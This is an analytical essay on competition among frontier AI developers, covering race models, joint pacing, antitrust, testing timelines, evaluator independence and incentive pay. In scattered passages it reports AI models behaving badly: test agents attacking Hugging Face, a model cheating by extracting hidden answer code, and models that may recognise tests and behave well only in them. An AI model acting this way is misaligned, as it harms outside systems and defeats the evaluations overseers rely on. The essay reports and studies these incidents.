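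Competition can even make companies too slow to release a model. Choi and colleagues consider two firms that can either release a model now or test it and decide later. If their technologies are similar, one firm's release shows the other whether its own model is safe, so each would like the other to go first. When the risk that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, the advantage of being early can cause a hasty release. At higher risk, the firms may wait for each other longer than would be best for their joint profits, and at still higher risk neither releases and both are right to wait. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update, but a company could not count on withdrawing a model that had escaped human control.

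### When two firms can slow down together

The teams in Armstrong's model and the firms in Bueno de Mesquita's each make one decision. Real companies watch each other and respond, which gives them a chance to cooperate. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can adjust their speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at any time.

A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever, and it can grow as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold.

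Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

If the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, three steps give the condition for joint pacing to pay at least as well as joint racing:

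1. If both firms pace, they advance at speed *g* and avoid all danger. Their profits grow at *g*(α − β), so each dollar of current profit is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) in total.
2. If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, each dollar of current profit is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).
3. Pacing is worth at least as much if the denominator in step 1 is no larger than the one in step 2, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

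The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up by pacing. Since the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

Suppose time is measured in years, *g* is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. The condition is then λ ≥ 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so the firms can sustain joint pacing if racing carries an effective hazard of at least about 2% a year. Below that, either firm would earn more by breaking away.

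If slowing down avoids a hazard above 0.02, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but they can still get stuck in a race because slowing down alone costs more. A firm that halves its speed gives up 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 in profit growth. If its rival also slows down, the firm gets back 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, for a net cost of 0.02. If the rival keeps racing, the firm gets nothing back, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is above 0.05.

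| Effective hazard per year | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Racing; lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 0.05 | Pacing; racing whatever happens is no longer each firm's best response to the other |

In the middle range, the obstacle is mistrust, which a credible agreement could overcome. In the lowest range, an agreement wouldn't hold, which is a problem if executives think the danger is small, or if they are right about the danger to their profits but ignore the danger to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so a hazard of 0.01 could be too low to restrain the firms and still be far too high for the public.

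Pacing is also harder when firms are well above the safety threshold. Safety would take so long to catch up, with the danger continuing meanwhile, that even firms willing to pace would rather keep racing. Firms could therefore respond better to a warning that they are slightly above the threshold than to a warning that they are far above it.

Secrecy is another obstacle. If firms can hide their progress for a time *L*, one that races secretly can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. With the same 8% discount rate and constant hazard of 0.021, the formulas imply that pacing can last only if each firm discovers the other's progress within about seven months. At a hazard of 0.03, pacing could last even with a lag of more than six years, because racing secretly is much more dangerous for the firm that does it.

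Armstrong and colleagues, in contrast, find that information makes a race more dangerous. Teams in their model can use it only to decide how much safety to cut, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to detect cheating and respond. Since AI companies compete for years, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them thinks it is about to win.

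### How much faster companies race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could slow companies down. The paper models three companies going through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when the companies race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

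These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months is an input to the calculation, and the 69 is its only result.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period when racing | 18 months | Scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | Same scenario |
| Number of companies | 3 | Same scenario |
| Computing power used for capability research when racing | 50% | Imposed |
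| Growth in computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Leadership prize as a share of the value at stake | 50% | Assumed |
| Effect of a one-year head start | Multiplies the odds of the prize by 2.5 | Chosen so that racing companies spend 50% on research |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | Result |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | Result |

The common rule would also practically stop capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

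The model is more useful for comparing the effects of the race and of external harm. In the model, a company accepts another month of delay if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, and π is the prize's share of the value at stake. κ, set at 0.075, measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. With three companies and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, and the 7.5% comes from the race. If the companies decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

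The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the gap between these thresholds, and each company's disregard for the danger to the others accounts for only half a point. But the two causes reinforce each other, because a company that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to the prize. Depending on which cause Gan removes first, the contest accounts for 91% or 39% of the difference in catastrophe risk, or 65% on average. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe when racing is 25% instead of 75%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ can explain why the companies would race as fast as Gan assumes.

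Gan's numbers also give a rough estimate of what a company loses by acting on one warning. If it arrives three weeks after two evenly matched rivals, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 32.2%. That small drop could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars if the prize is large enough.

### Slowing down alone

The models differ on whether one careful company would make the others careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the optimistic conclusion that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may benefit. A rival that expects the company to change its mind has no reason to slow down.

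In Gan's calibration, if one company cuts research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. The careful company would be tempted to speed up again, so Gan doesn't expect a voluntary pledge to last.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a leader benefits from slowing down depends on its rival's strategy. If the rival will also go slowly once it has caught up, the leader can slow down and let it catch up. If the rival always races, the leader gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead. In one of their examples, with a hazard in the middle range, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The difference is only 1.5%, so a leader that cared even slightly about harm to outsiders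 might accept it. However, a company that is level with a racing rival would not reduce the danger by slowing down, because the hazard depends only on whoever is ahead.

The argument that rivals won't wait has some force when a company is deciding whether to halt its research for years, but much less when an employee asks for better security during tests. That safeguard may take only a few weeks, and it protects the company whatever its rivals do.

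### An experiment on falling behind

Direct evidence of how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them, each playing a company. The analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the opponent did.

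From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and the players split the prize if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds, with a maximum of 60%, had a 40% chance of ending up with nothing.

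Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

The result in the title comes from later, exploratory analyses. Players copied each other. If a player had chosen Safe and the race was level, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round by 80% to 90%. The evidence that players took more risks when behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when players' first moves were left out (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to take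 risks.

The game's rules may also explain part of the effect. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Are More Diverse* that a player who finishes behind never faces the setback. Someone who expects to lose can therefore choose Unsafe at almost no risk, so the choice need not come from fear. By contrast, an AI company in second place can certainly cause an accident. Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the game, but the models responded to being ahead or behind in such different ways that their results don't settle the question.

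Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without one. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. Still, the copying result suggests that one company's shortcut could spread even among people who don't enjoy taking risks.

### The race to the top

Companies that copy each other's shortcuts might also copy each other's safeguards. Dario Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can start a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then putting companies that don't follow it at a disadvantage, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

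Much of the pressure on AI companies to match a competitor's responsible practices comes from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

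The mechanism is plausible, and it resembles the way Tsoy's travel agencies spend more on safety to win business from each other. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. The pressure should also be strongest for things job candidates can see, such as a published policy or a famous research team, and weaker for things they can't easily see, such as an extra three weeks spent testing a model. Competition could therefore raise standards for visible practices while lowering them for hidden ones.

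A company that is ahead may also be able to be more cautious. In Armstrong's model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win would also give it 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader could choose a safety level of at most 0.2.

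This supports Anthropic's strategy of trying to lead, but only if the leader uses its advantage to improve safety. Amodei admits that being ahead makes the race to the top work better but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. A sceptic could answer that every company would like to be the responsible leader, and they can't all be in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

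### Plans to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

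In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had started to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's test agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. If he is right, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed is too simple, because slowing AI too early would also have slowed safety research.

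Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, mainly China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with evaluators. The evaluators would also reduce how long a company can hide its progress, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

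On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

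In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing frontier AI development as a whole. He also announced that Anthropic would start with a small speed limit of its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports the details of that limit and of a delay to Anthropic's next model.

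| Measure | Who has agreed to it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Secrecy, but not speed |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Neither speed nor release dates |
| 14-day wait after training a frontier model | Anthropic | Use of the model for research on more capable models |
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model |
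| 60- to 90-day wait | Nobody yet; Amodei wants a law | The same research use as the 14-day wait |

Anthropic announced its six-week delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The delay is modest, but it counts as acting on governance concerns if the company carries it out. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Perhaps investors thought the delay was too short to matter, or liked the idea of a law that would slow down other developers.

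Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that AI, once it can improve itself, needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total.

Gan argues that the accord, which sets no speed limit, won't slow the race either, because each company still gains as much as before from being early. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. But audits could still help if they led every company to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%. In the model, the chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would also race faster. The accord doesn't require companies to raise that share.

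### Who would gain from a speed limit

Leading companies might support regulation because it keeps newcomers out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against Amodei, whose "doomsday fears" it says "conveniently crush his competition". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

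A company's support for rules is weak evidence of its motives. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that companies may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that wants relief from that pressure would therefore ask for the same law as one trying to protect its position.

A legal limit that applies only to the most capable models restricts the leading company most and lets smaller companies catch up. Audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for large and small companies, so they favour large ones unless the law exempts companies far from the frontier. Amodei's proposals include both kinds of rule, and their effect on competition would depend mostly on who has to follow them.

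US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so AI companies can't simply agree to slow down. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to delay better products could look much like an agreement to restrict output, even if the real motive is safety. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

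Companies have more freedom to cooperate on research and standards. Gan notes that the Department of Justice judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting under the rule of reason. Another Lawfare article proposes that the department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance applying the same rule to good-faith safety research, and that lawmakers create safe harbours for it. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

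Antitrust law gives companies a real reason not to agree on a joint slowdown. But it doesn't explain why a company ignores a warning about its own product, because the company can fix its security or postpone a release without anyone's permission.

### Rivalry with China

Critics of the July statement called it naive about China because a US law can bind US companies but not Chinese ones. If a Chinese developer kept racing, American companies would be slowing down while in the lead, and their rival would not.

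*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate what a country would gain by winning, and that racing makes its opponent more likely to race. This resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each side races because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries, but governments are harder to predict than companies that maximise profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In Armstrong's terms, enmity could be much higher between the two countries than between two companies in California.

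Amodei argues that if US companies are ahead of China, they can slow down together for a while without being overtaken, and he wants to keep export controls on advanced chips so that the lead lasts. The size of the lead limits how long they can slow down, and a larger slowdown would need China's cooperation. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help each side learn about accidents but wouldn't oblige either to slow down.

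## Release dates and the time left for testing

Each AI developer picks a launch date for its next model, and safety testers get whatever time is left after training. Suppose a company plans five months of training and six weeks of testing before a launch it has already announced. If training runs four weeks late, the testers have two weeks. Managers can launch a trained model before testing is finished, so most earlier delays shorten the testing.

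Nobody knows in advance how long testing should take. A model that passes everything may need two weeks. If testers find that a model can help someone make a weapon, they have to work out how serious the problem is, engineers have to build a safeguard, and the testers then have to try to break it. A schedule that assumes the usual clean result leaves no time for this work, even though testing is meant to find such problems. By the last week of testing, the company has probably briefed customers and reserved computers for the launch, so a bad result costs it much more than it would have three months earlier.

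### Deadlines without rivals

The deadline effect is the loss of quality when people hurry to finish by a certain date, whoever set it, so it can happen to a company with no competitors. A race adds the fear that somebody else will finish first, which makes people choose an earlier date, or stop checking sooner even if they have no date to meet. In AI companies, rivals influence which date executives choose, and the date then determines how much testing gets cut. An agreement between developers to slow down would relieve the pressure from rivals, but each company would still have launch dates.

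Some of the best evidence on deadlines comes from drug regulators, who don't compete to sell anything. In 1992 Congress set deadlines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, initially 12 months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. If the FDA didn't meet the deadline for at least 90% of drugs, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that approvals then piled up just before the deadlines. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell steeply after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new "black-box" warning,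 the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

Such problems are rare, so the ratios are more alarming than the underlying rates. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the rates from an earlier study, also led by Carpenter. Of 97 drugs approved close to the deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. Carpenter said nobody could know, for any single drug, that two more months would have made the difference. FDA officials disputed that study, and a later analysis also cast doubt on how robust the pattern was.

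Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern without any formal deadline. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months, although nobody formally judges them on their total for the year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The researchers found no sign that the December drugs were more novel or that companies had timed risky applications to arrive then. They can't say whether the public loses overall, because patients also benefit from getting a useful drug sooner.

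Both studies suggest a reason that officials in a hurry tend to approve. Everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. An AI executive is in the same position, and is further tempted to approve because the product belongs to their own company.

### The effect of a race

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how competing to publish first affects the work of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of the credit goes to whoever publishes a structure first. A public database scores each structure on objective measures of quality, so they could compare careful work with hasty work.

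The researchers used facts known before each project began to predict how many citations the protein structure would receive. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The higher-ranked proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

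The gap in quality between promising protein structures and the rest was smaller among some federally funded groups whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and who care less about publishing first. If promising structures were poorer only because important proteins are harder to study, the gap should have been just as large for these groups. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who believed that a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

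Other teams later fixed most of the poor structures by repeating the experiments, which has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI companies can also fix a model after release, but they cannot undo the damage from an attack it helped someone carry out.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises the report, which relied on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week, and one called the change "reckless". The sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time.

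OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Some of the complaints were also about which models OpenAI tested. It had promised to train special versions of its models to find out how much they could help with misuse such as making biological weapons, but reportedly did this only with older, weaker models. It also tested "checkpoints", versions saved before training is complete. A former employee considered this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models.

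People who are unhappy about a deadline are more likely to talk to journalists, and six months may have been unusually long. Published figures from outside testers are more mixed. Some come from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), and others from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

| Model | Year | Time for outside testers | Source |
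|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Six months | Financial Times, via TechBriefly |
| o3 | 2025 | Under a week for some, three weeks for METR | Financial Times, via TechBriefly; The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | 2025 | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | METR's access began four weeks before release | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | 10 business days for METR | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 10 business days for METR | METR |

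Every model in the table after GPT-4 got far less testing time than GPT-4 did, though the time didn't shrink with every release. The table mixes companies, testers and kinds of test, so it can't establish a precise trend. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, twice what METR had for either of the 2026 models. In July 2026, some testers were still complaining that their time had shrunk, in some cases from weeks to days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

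Some companies have also launched models before publishing their safety reports. OpenAI released its deep research agent in February 2025, about three weeks before its safety report. Google did much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, calling the first release experimental, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report the following month. For several weeks, people were using models whose tests nobody outside the company could check. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, because a company can finish testing and still be slow to write up the results.

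### Testers who depend on an invitation

Outside testers are well placed to notice that they have too little time, but they need the company's permission to test at all. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why testing periods are short and access is limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also finds that access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

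METR depends on developers less for fees than for access to their models and free use of them for research. It assessed Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the exercise, including a "silent exit option" for the companies taking part.

The companies also have some control over what testers publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's 2026 summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

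A tester who publicly complains about getting only ten days to test a model may get none next time, and the company can invite someone less demanding. The public would then know even less about the next model. Even a principled tester may decide to accept the ten days and mention the limits in a footnote.

When testers have little time with a model, they also rely more on the company's own information. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests itself.

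Testers can still disagree with a company in public. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The following month, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

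METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic removed anything from METR's reports. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* uses that right to disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. A good contract can therefore protect a tester's freedom to disagree, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The access itself also depended on Anthropic choosing to offer it.

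### What a day of testing is worth

OpenAI's point about automation is serious, because a day of testing in 2026 can include far more tests than a day in 2023. If testers run *n* independent tests and never see a model do a particular dangerous thing, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. At that confidence, 300 clean tests by hand would rule out rates above 1%, and 30,000 clean automated tests run over a weekend would rule out rates above 0.01%.

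The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of the 30,000 tests count, and the limit rises to 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the testers learn nothing about real use from running more.

Models also cheat, which makes the results harder to interpret. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. How METR counted such attempts heavily affected its estimate of the model's abilities.

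Testers also run out of sufficiently hard tests. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Another week with the same tasks would have been little use, but several months to write harder ones might have helped. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

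Harder tests can also be expensive. Axios reports that EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Other testers lost some of their testing time because they had to share a connection to the model that limited how many questions they could ask.

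Automation doesn't shorten every kind of testing work. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests, build tools for a particular model or repeat tests that failed. A short testing period is therefore good evidence that this work didn't happen, but a long one is weaker evidence that it did. This is especially true for the risk of losing control of AI, where, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

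The number of days before launch also matters less if a model can do harm before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concludes that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a clever model with bad aims could already cause harm during training or internal tests. An extra month of testing in an insecure environment could increase the danger.

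### Ways to protect the testing

The simplest way to protect testing time is to require a minimum period. If the law required 20 business days, a company that finished training with less time than that before its planned launch would have to delay the launch. Its rivals would be bound by the same rule, so the delay would put it at less of a disadvantage. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a lot during those 20 days, so the testers may examine a different version from the one the public gets.

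annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a way round this. The developer would send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety testing. If the developer changed the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, take longer to appear. It would apply to use inside the company too, as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait does for some research.

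The proposal lets training continue during the waiting period. If each wait blocked further training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. But the waiting period guarantees only time, so a company could comply while assigning too few testers or giving them too little access to the model.

If a test gives a worrying result in the second month of training, the company still has time to change the training and has made fewer promises than it will have later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends testing both during and after large training runs for this reason. Testers would still have to check the final model, since it might have abilities that earlier versions lacked. Chan thinks that earlier tests, tighter test environments and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to securely contain a system much smarter than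 its builders.

Outside testers based at the company could follow a model from the start instead of arriving two weeks before launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most outside testers have worked remotely, without access to the company's internal systems. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A yearly audit can reveal that a company keeps cutting its tests short, but it may come months after the model's release.

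The third approach is to let someone without a launch target decide on the release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that regulators could eventually authorise the release of high-risk models and demand more tests or safeguards first. This would remove the conflict of interest, but the drug studies suggest it might not remove the hurry. The FDA has no product to launch, yet its approvals bunched up before deadlines that Congress had set to speed up its reviews. They also bunched up in December, apparently just from an informal wish to finish the year's work.

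An independent decision-maker therefore also needs protection from targets for the number or speed of approvals. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a rush get a second review before they go on sale. An AI company could do the same with any model its reviewers cleared in the last few days before a planned launch. The second review would have to happen after the original launch date, and the reviewers' bonuses couldn't depend on how quickly they finished it.

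## Pay, budgets and authority inside the company

A reviewer who earns a bonus for speed has a reason to be less thorough, because a company can easily measure how long a review took but not how good it was. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when a job combines a task that is easy to measure with one that is hard to measure, strong rewards for the first can draw effort away from the second. The owners of an AI company may therefore want more safety work than their pay system encourages.

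One of their examples is teaching. Critics of paying teachers by test scores argue that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which standardised tests don't capture. Some might also find easier ways to raise scores. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

### A bonus for growth

Suppose a product manager at an AI company works 40 hours a week and divides them between user growth and safety. Each hour on growth is worth $300 to the owners. The first 10 hours on safety are worth $1,000 each, because they make an expensive accident less likely, and further hours are worth nothing. The owners would want 10 hours on safety and 30 on growth.

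On a fixed salary, the manager has no financial reason to prefer either task and can do what the owners ask. Then the company adds a bonus for new users, which comes to $20 for each hour of growth work. The manager now loses $20 in bonus pay for every hour spent on safety, and therefore stops working on safety and works 50 hours on growth.

| Per week | Fixed salary | Growth bonus |
|---|---|---|
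| Hours on growth | 30 | 50 |
| Hours on safety | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the growth work | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| Value of the safety work | $10,000 | $0 |
| Cost of the bonus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Left for the owners, before salary | $19,000 | $14,000 |

The manager does two-thirds more growth work, so the company's user numbers look excellent, but the owners are $5,000 a week worse off. The manager would have to spend about 68 hours a week on growth to make up for the missing safety work.

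The company could also try to reward safety, but it can see only whether an accident happens, not how safe the product is. Suppose the safety work cuts the chance of an accident from 3% a year to 1%, and skipping it earns the manager an extra $10,000 a year. The company would have to fine the manager $500,000 after an accident to offset that gain. Few managers could pay that, and one who did all the safety work would still have a 1% chance each year of owing it.

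In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee who dislikes risk wants extra pay of ½*r*α²σ² if their pay depends partly on luck. *r* measures the dislike of risk, α is the reward per unit of measured performance, and σ² is how much luck affects the measurement. Rewarding safety therefore costs more when luck has a larger effect on how it is measured. If the company responds by rewarding safety less, it also has to reduce the reward for growth, because an employee will work on both only if an hour on each pays the same. If the company can't measure safety at all, a fixed salary may be the best it can offer.

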